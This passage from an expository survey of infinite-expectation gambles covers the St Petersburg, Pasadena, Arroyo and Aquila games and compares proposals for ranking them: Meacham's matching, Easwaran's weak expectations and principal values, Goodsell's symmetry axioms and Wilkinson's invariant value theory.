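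Meacham's method can also rank gambles when neither stochastically dominates the other, as with the Leningrad games. Leningrad offers a 1/4 chance of at least 10 units, because it pays that much whenever the first two tosses land tails, while Leningradskij offers only a 3/16 chance. But at every payoff level outside the range from 8 to 10, Leningradskij has at least as good a chance of paying that much or more. Meacham's method matches the payoffs from worst to best. Leningradskij then falls short by a total of only 1/8 of a unit, and its surplus is infinite, so the method ranks it higher.

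The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tries to build a similar case from the Moscow game, which is St Petersburg played with a coin that has a 0.4 chance of heads. Long runs of tails are more likely, so Moscow stochastically dominates St Petersburg. Contrary to the entry, Moscow still dominates if it pays one unit less than St Petersburg on toss 100, because its player is far more likely to get past toss 100 and win more. Moscow stops dominating if it pays one unit less on toss 1 instead, since St Petersburg then guarantees at least 2 units and Moscow doesn't. Meacham's method still makes Moscow infinitely better.

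### Double or nothing

These verdicts conflict with the idea behind Colyvan's rule, although they look attractive. Let S be the St Petersburg game with its prizes halved, so that it pays 2^(*n*−1) units, or 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Let D be S followed by an extra fair coin toss, which doubles the prize on heads and cancels it on tails. Let D′ be S followed by the same toss, but with the prize cancelled on heads and doubled on tails.

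| Extra coin | S | D | D′ | S − D | D′ − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2^(*n*−1) | 2^*n* | 0 | −2^(*n*−1) | −2^(*n*−1) |
| Tails | 2^(*n*−1) | 0 | 2^*n* | 2^(*n*−1) | 2^(*n*−1) |

The last two columns are identical, so any rule that depends only on state-wise differences must rank S above D exactly when it ranks D′ above S.

Stochastic dominance ranks S above both D and D′. S pays 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8 and so on. D is the same except that it pays 0 instead of 1 with probability 1/2. D′ has the same probabilities and payoffs as D. So S is better than both, a ranking that no rule based only on state-wise differences can allow.

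Colyvan's rule avoids the contradiction because it doesn't rank these games. Each value of *n* contributes a gain of 1/4 and a loss of 1/4 to the comparison of S with D, so the total gain and the total loss are both infinite. An extension that ranks the games has to give something up. Meacham's extension makes S better than D by 1/2 and D′ worse than S by 1/2, even though the differences are the same in every state.

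As a result, whether someone should accept a side bet on Meacham's theory can oddly depend on which gamble they already hold. Suppose the bet wins 2^(*n*−1) if the extra coin lands heads and loses the same amount if it lands tails. Adding the bet to S gives D, and adding it to D′ gives S. On Meacham's theory, someone who holds S should refuse the bet, while someone who holds D′ should pay up to half a unit for it. Risk aversion can't explain the difference, since the payoffs are already in units of utility.

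Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved a stronger result in *Preference for Equivalent Random Variables* (2009), which needs only stochastic equivalence. In Meacham's simplified version, the losing side of the extra coin pays 1 unit instead of nothing. Call the resulting games C and C′. Both now have the same probabilities and payoffs as S, so all three are equally good. It seems that the differences C − S and S − C′ should then each be as good as nothing, and so as good as each other, but C − S is one unit higher than S − C′ in every state.

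### Which principle should go?

Vallentyne and Lauwers respond by rejecting both stochastic equivalence and stochastic dominance. There is a strong argument for their position. Suppose the player learns *n* before the extra toss. Whatever *n* is, S is then a sure 2^(*n*−1) units and D is an even chance of twice that or nothing, so they have the same expected value. A player who pays half a unit to have S instead of D therefore knows that she will think the money wasted as soon as she learns *n*. The argument isn't decisive, because, as explained earlier, the St Petersburg game by itself produces this kind of conflict for anyone who assigns it infinite expectation.

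Meacham keeps the two principles and restricts the ones that conflict with them. He argues that replacing a payoff by an even chance of double or nothing is harmless if it happens only finitely many times, but getting from S to D takes infinitely many replacements, one for each prize. He points out that everyone needs some such limit. If a sure unit is replaced by an even chance of 2 or nothing, then the 2 by an even chance of 4 or nothing, and so on forever, the chance of ending up with anything shrinks to zero, and a sure unit has become a sure nothing. This supports having a limit, but not necessarily Meacham's, because the sure unit disappears through repeated replacement of the same prize, whereas D replaces each prize in S only once. Someone could forbid endless replacement of one prize and still hold that S and D are equally good.

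Meacham similarly concludes that an average must lie between the gambles it averages only when there are finitely many states. His theory ranks S above both D and D′, even though in every state S pays the average of what D and D′ pay.

Meacham replies to the 2009 proof by rejecting its premise that if neither X nor Y is preferable to the other, and neither Y nor Z is, then neither X nor Z is. He is right that this fails when some gambles are unranked, as in the earlier example of Altadena, Pasadena and doing nothing. But the proof can be restated in terms of equally good gambles, and Meacham accepts that if X is as good as Y and Y is as good as Z, then X is as good as Z. He must then reject the step from "C is as good as S" to "C − S is as good as doing nothing", because his theory makes C and S equally good but doesn't rank C − S against doing nothing. He therefore gives up the principle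 that a comparison depends only on the differences between payoffs in each state, which is the idea Colyvan started from.

His main defence of stochastic equivalence is that only payoffs and their probabilities seem relevant to what a person should choose. If she cares only about money, the mechanism that produces it shouldn't matter. Vallentyne and Lauwers can answer that a choice between two gambles should also depend on how their payoffs compare in each state. According to Meacham, Colyvan and Hájek treat the conflict as a reason for caution about the stochastic principles without taking a side.

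Restricting stochastic equivalence to games on separate coins, where Colyvan's rule most needs supplementing, still leads to the same contradiction. Let S* be a game just like S but played with its own coin. S, C and C′ each have the same probabilities and payoffs as S*, and none of them shares a coin with it. The restricted principle therefore makes each of them as good as S*, so they are as good as one another, and the earlier proof still applies. Anyone who wants identical games on separate coins to be equally good has to deny that state-wise differences alone determine which gamble is better.

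## Giving an undefined game a value of its own

If the Pasadena game had a value of its own, a player could compare it with any sure payoff, and Altadena would be one unit better even if the two games used separate coins. Colyvan's rule gives neither result. In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran (2008) proposed finding the value from what happens when someone plays the game many times.

### The long-run average

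Two theorems connect expected value with repeated play. Suppose someone repeatedly plays an ordinary gamble with an expected value of 2 and tracks her average payoff per play. The weak law of large numbers implies that at any given point after enough plays, her average is very probably close to 2. The strong law implies that, with probability 1, her average eventually gets close to 2 and stays close from then on.

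Nothing like the strong law holds for the Pasadena game. Sprenger and Heesen report Easwaran's proof that, with probability 1, the average will at some point rise above any number you choose and at some point fall below it. But the weak law's conclusion holds, with ln 2 as the limit. After a very large number of plays, the average is probably near 0.69, although a huge gain or loss will eventually move it away again. Easwaran calls ln 2 the game's *weak expectation*. The general idea is older, and *The mean* (2012) credits it to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov.

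A gamble has a weak expectation if it meets two conditions:

1. As *x* grows, *x* times the chance of a payoff larger than *x* in size (gain or loss) tends to 0.
2. The expected value computed only from payoffs between −*x* and *x* tends to a finite limit. That limit is the weak expectation.

Condition 1 keeps any single payoff from dominating the average. Over *x* plays, one payoff larger than *x* moves the average by more than one unit, and the chance of at least one such payoff is at most the product in condition 1.

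Pasadena's payoffs never get smaller in size from one toss to the next. If *x* lies between 2^*k*/*k* and 2^(*k*+1)/(*k*+1), only games that last more than *k* tosses have payoffs larger than *x* in size, and a game lasts that long with probability 1/2^*k*. So *x* times this probability is less than 2/(*k*+1), which tends slowly to 0 as *k* grows. In a thousand plays, the chance of at least one payoff larger than 1,000 in size is about 11%. In a million plays, the chance of at least one larger than a million is still about 6%.

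For the second condition, leaving out payoffs larger than *x* means stopping the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … after toss *k*, so the limit is ln 2. Adding the terms in toss order gives the same answer only because that happens to be the order of payoff size. The dart version of the game has the same payoffs with the same probabilities, so its limit is also ln 2, and shuffling the cards doesn't change it.

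Altadena's weak expectation is 1 + ln 2, regardless of which coin decides the game. The St Petersburg game has no finite weak expectation, because the product in condition 1 equals 1 whenever *x* = 2^*k*, and the truncated expected values grow without limit. Weak expectations alone therefore can't rank Petrograd above St Petersburg, which is the comparison Colyvan's rule handles most easily.

### Pricing a single play

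Easwaran defends using the weak expectation as a price by considering repeated play. Someone who keeps paying 0.79 for the Pasadena game will very probably have lost about 0.1 units per play once she has played enough times. Easwaran thinks this should also guide her when she plays only once.

Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth, and that nobody should rely on it without further information. But a typical play can also come out far from the long-run average when a gamble has an ordinary expected value. A one in a million chance of a billion units has an expected value of 1,000 and nearly always pays nothing. Anyone who accepts expected value for that gamble needs a reason other than this gap to reject weak expectations.

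Sprenger and Heesen object to valuing the average of many Pasadena payoffs at about ln 2. Suppose the average of *n* plays has a 99.9% chance of being within 0.1 of ln 2. A player must ignore the other 0.1% to conclude that the average is worth about ln 2. But like a single payoff, the average has no expected value, however large *n* is. She can ignore results with a total probability below 0.1% and still reach opposite conclusions. If she ignores only some of the worst results, her possible losses are limited and her expected gain is infinite, so she should pay any finite price to play. If she ignores only some of the best, she should pay any finite price to avoid playing. She could ignore very good and very bad results evenly, but Sprenger and Heesen reply that this assumes the privileged treatment she was supposed to justify.

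This seems a good objection to deriving the price from the long run, since ordinary expected value doesn't require anyone to ignore unlikely results. It doesn't rule out other reasons to treat gains and losses evenly.

Sprenger and Heesen find a use for weak expectations when utility is bounded above and below. If the Pasadena game pays in dollars, people with different bounded utility functions for money may disagree about the price of one game, but their prices for the average payoff of *n* games all approach ln 2 dollars as *n* grows. The theorem doesn't determine the price of a single play, and it applies only to people for whom Pasadena already has an ordinary expected utility.

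### Cutting off large payoffs

Bartha's Arroyo game pays 2, −3, 4, −5, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, …. The *n*th payoff has size *n* + 1 and probability 1/(*n*(*n*+1)), and the signs alternate. The probability-weighted payoffs are again 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, …. Cutting off the large payoffs again gives ln 2 in the limit, and the game meets the second condition.

Arroyo fails the first condition. Since 1/(*n*(*n*+1)) equals 1/*n* − 1/(*n*+1), the probabilities beyond the *n*th add up to 1/(*n*+1). That is the chance of a payoff larger than *n* + 1 in size, so the product at *x* = *n* + 1 is exactly 1 for every *n*. In a million plays there is a 63% chance of at least one payoff larger than a million in size, and in a billion plays there is the same chance of at least one larger than a billion. The average payoff never becomes likely to be near any particular number, however many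 times the game is played.

It would be odd to assign the Pasadena game a value of ln 2 but assign no value to the Arroyo game. In *Principal Values and Weak Expectations*, Easwaran (2014) considered replacing condition 1 with a weaker requirement and using the limit in condition 2, called the *principal value*, as a game's value. The Arroyo game's principal value is ln 2.

The existence of a limit is not enough, because adding a constant to every payoff can leave a game without one. Suppose a coin toss is added to the St Petersburg game to decide whether the player wins the prize or loses the same amount. Gains and losses cancel at every cut-off, so the limit is zero. If one unit is then added to every payoff, the prize of 1,024 becomes 1,025 and the loss of 1,024 becomes a loss of 1,023. A cut-off at 1,024 includes the loss of 1,023 but excludes the prize of 1,025, which lowers the truncated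 expected value from about 1 to about 1/2. The same thing happens near every power of 2, so the improved game has no principal value. Easwaran held that adding a constant to every payoff should add that constant to the game's value. The method therefore requires *stable tails*, meaning that payoffs close to the cut-off contribute so little that moving the cut-off by a fixed amount makes no difference in the limit. The Pasadena and Arroyo games both meet this requirement.

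The choice of −*n* and *n* as cut-offs still needs a justification. If we cut off Arroyo's losses at −*n* and its gains at 2*n*, the limit becomes 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.04, which is also the sum of the series when its terms are ordered with two gains for every loss. The same uneven cut leaves Pasadena at ln 2, because under condition 1 the payoffs between *n* and 2*n* contribute less and less as *n* grows. Principal values thus bring back some of the dependence on order that weak expectations had removed. Wilkinson notes that Easwaran himself raised the objection that principal values are arbitrary, which is a good reason to stay agnostic about them.

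### Averaging the difference

Vallentyne and Lauwers combine weak expectations with Colyvan's idea by first taking the difference between two gambles in each state, then taking the weak expectation of that difference. They therefore rank the combined game described earlier, St Petersburg plus Pasadena, above St Petersburg by ln 2, although neither game has a finite weak expectation. Someone who held both tickets through many plays would very probably find that the combined game had paid about 0.69 more per play.

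The combined rule also ranks Altadena above Pasadena when the two games use separate coins. Over many plays, their averages are probably close to 1 + ln 2 and ln 2, so the average difference is probably close to 1. The rule doesn't rank Petrograd above St Petersburg on separate coins, because the difference between those two games has such large and frequent extremes that it fails condition 1.

### Shifting, stretching and negating

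Goodsell (2025) derives the value ln 2 in *Symmetries of Value* without repeated play or cut-offs. The argument uses two principles. The first is that if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when every payoff in both rises by the same amount or is multiplied by the same positive number. The second is that the ranking reverses when every payoff in both changes sign.

These sound like the familiar point that utility has no natural zero or unit, but that point is only about labels. The same day can be 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Goodsell's principles are about changing the outcomes, as if every day became ten degrees warmer, and Goodsell proves that they don't follow from the background axioms, which are these:

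- *Completeness and transitivity.* Of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other, and "at least as good as" carries along a chain.
- *Independence.* A is at least as good as B exactly when a given chance of A, with some gamble C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B with C otherwise.
- *Expected value for simple gambles.* Expected value ranks gambles with finitely many possible payoffs, and payoffs have no upper or lower limit.
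- *Stochastic dominance.*

Goodsell also treats a gamble as nothing more than a list of payoffs and probabilities, so stochastic equivalence is true from the start.

Goodsell's axioms imply that the alternating St Petersburg game is worth exactly −1/2, although it has no weak expectation and no principal value. The game, A, pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, with the usual probabilities, so the weighted payoffs are −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − … and their running total alternates between −1 and 0. If the first toss lands heads, A pays −2. If it lands tails, the player faces A again with every payoff multiplied by −2. Suppose A is better than a sure −1/2. Multiplying by −2 reverses the ranking, so the game after tails is worse than a sure 1. A is then an even chance of −2 and something worse than 1, which is worse than −1/2, contradicting the supposition. Supposing that A is worse than −1/2 leads to a contradiction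 in the same way, so by completeness A and a sure −1/2 are equally good.

The principles also recover much of relative expectation theory. A symmetric gamble, in which each gain is as likely as a loss of the same size, must be worth zero, because negating its payoffs leaves it unchanged but must also reverse its ranking against zero. One such gamble is an even chance of two games, Pasadena with half a unit added to each payoff and the exact negative of that game. Adding half a unit to every payoff of this gamble turns it into an even chance of Altadena and negated Pasadena, which is therefore worth 1/2. An even chance of Pasadena and negated Pasadena is symmetric, so it is worth zero. Replacing Pasadena with Altadena on a one-half chance therefore adds half a unit, as it should if Altadena is one unit better.

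Goodsell extends this to any two gambles whose payoffs can be matched so that the difference takes only finitely many values. Going further requires a continuity axiom. Under this axiom, if every gamble in a sequence is at least as good as B, and the expected size of the gap between these gambles and A shrinks to zero, then A is at least as good as B. Given the other principles, the axiom is equivalent to a version of relative expectation theory that is stronger than Colyvan's, because it allows any matching of the two gambles' payoffs, whichever states they occur in. But this version applies only when the difference has an expected value. In the double-or-nothing example, the difference between S and D is symmetric and so worth zero, while stochastic dominance still makes S better than D.

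Adding continuity gives the Pasadena game a value of ln 2. Goodsell compares this game with Highland Park, which has the same gains but larger losses.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Pasadena | Highland Park | Probability × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 8/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −16/3 | 1/12 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 32/5 | 0 |
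| 6 | 1/64 | −32/3 | −64/5 | 1/30 |

The last column has no negative terms, and its total, 1/2 + 1/12 + 1/30 + …, is ln 2 in any order. So Pasadena is ln 2 better than Highland Park, and it remains to show that Highland Park is worth zero.

Each gain in Highland Park comes with a loss twice as large and half as likely. These don't automatically cancel, because a half chance of double the payoffs isn't always as good as the original game. For example, St Petersburg is an even chance of 2 units and a doubled St Petersburg game, so it is one unit better than an even chance of the doubled game and nothing. Goodsell therefore has to check this particular case. Let Q be the game that pays only Highland Park's gains, with their probabilities scaled up to total 1. By relative expectation theory, Q is as good as a quarter chance of 4Q. Suppose Q were better than a half chance of 2Q. Then 2Q would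 be better than a half chance of 4Q, so a half chance of 2Q would be better than a quarter chance of 4Q, which is as good as Q. This contradicts the supposition, and supposing that Q is worse leads to a contradiction in the same way, so Q is as good as a half chance of 2Q. Highland Park is a 2/3 chance of Q and a 1/3 chance of −2Q, so it is as good as a 1/3 chance of 2Q and a 1/3 chance of −2Q, with nothing otherwise, which is symmetric and worth zero.

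The axioms also give Arroyo a value of ln 2. Adding half a unit to every payoff makes them 2.5, −2.5, 4.5, −4.5 and so on. Each gain is more likely than the matching loss, and after the equal chances cancel, the rest has an expected value of 0.5 + ln 2. Subtracting the added half unit leaves ln 2. The negation principle is a reason to treat gains and losses of the same size evenly, so it gives principal values some of the support they lacked.

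These results depend on the axioms, and Goodsell lists several that others dispute. Leonard Savage, Peter Hammond and, more recently, Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs have argued for limits on utility. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, along with Lauwers and Vallentyne, question whether only payoffs and probabilities matter. Luc Lauwers has shown that, given the other axioms, completeness is unacceptable to constructive mathematicians, who require a way to construct whatever they claim exists. Goodsell proves that the principles are jointly consistent, but the proof shows that a complete ranking exists without constructing one.

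Completeness looks like the most vulnerable of these axioms, because it requires every undefined game to be better than, worse than or exactly as good as each sure amount, and whether that is true was part of the original question. Without completeness, the argument about the alternating St Petersburg game shows only that the game is neither better nor worse than −1/2. Goodsell's consistency proof starts from an incomplete ranking that compares truncated expected values, and this ranking doesn't order the game relative to −1/2.

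### Obvious rankings that are still missing

Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, argues that the existing extensions of expected value often give no ranking even where the right one seems obvious. The later paper on the value of the future gives examples based on the Aquila game, a simplified model of the total value of the distant future. Its payoff *v* can be any number, with probability density

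*a* / (*b* + |*v*|√|*v*|)

for some positive constants *a* and *b*. The chance of a payoff larger than *x* in size shrinks only about as fast as 1/√*x*, so *x* times that chance grows without limit and the game has no weak expectation.

In one example, a policy raises the chance that humanity survives. If humanity survives, the value of the future follows a version of the Aquila game that favours gains over losses. Otherwise, the value is zero. Raising the chance of survival seems clearly better, but the relative expectation is undefined, even when payoffs are matched from worst to best as in Meacham's theory. Giving each option its own principal value doesn't help either, because both options' truncated expected values grow without limit.

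Wilkinson's proposal, *Invariant Value Theory*, cuts off payoffs by probability instead of size. It lays out a gamble's payoffs along a line, as Meacham does, removes equal short stretches from both ends, and takes the expected value of what remains. The limit as the stretches shrink to nothing is the gamble's invariant value. This equals the weak expectation wherever there is one, so Pasadena gets ln 2. A gamble symmetric about any number gets that number, and Wilkinson defends removing equal stretches on this ground. To compare two gambles that have no finite invariant value, the theory subtracts one's payoffs from the other's along the line before removing the ends. This ranks the policy that makes survival more likely above doing nothing.

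The theory implies that any increase in the chance of such a future, however small, is better than any finite benefit today, however large, which is hard to accept. Wilkinson suspects that no faithful extension of expected value can avoid this. The theory also violates Independence, because mixing two gambles with a third changes which payoffs fall in the removed stretches. Wilkinson defends the theory by proving that any theory that satisfies Independence in full generality must give up at least one of several other conditions that together seem just as plausible. Goodsell's axioms include Independence, so they must conflict with at least one of those conditions.
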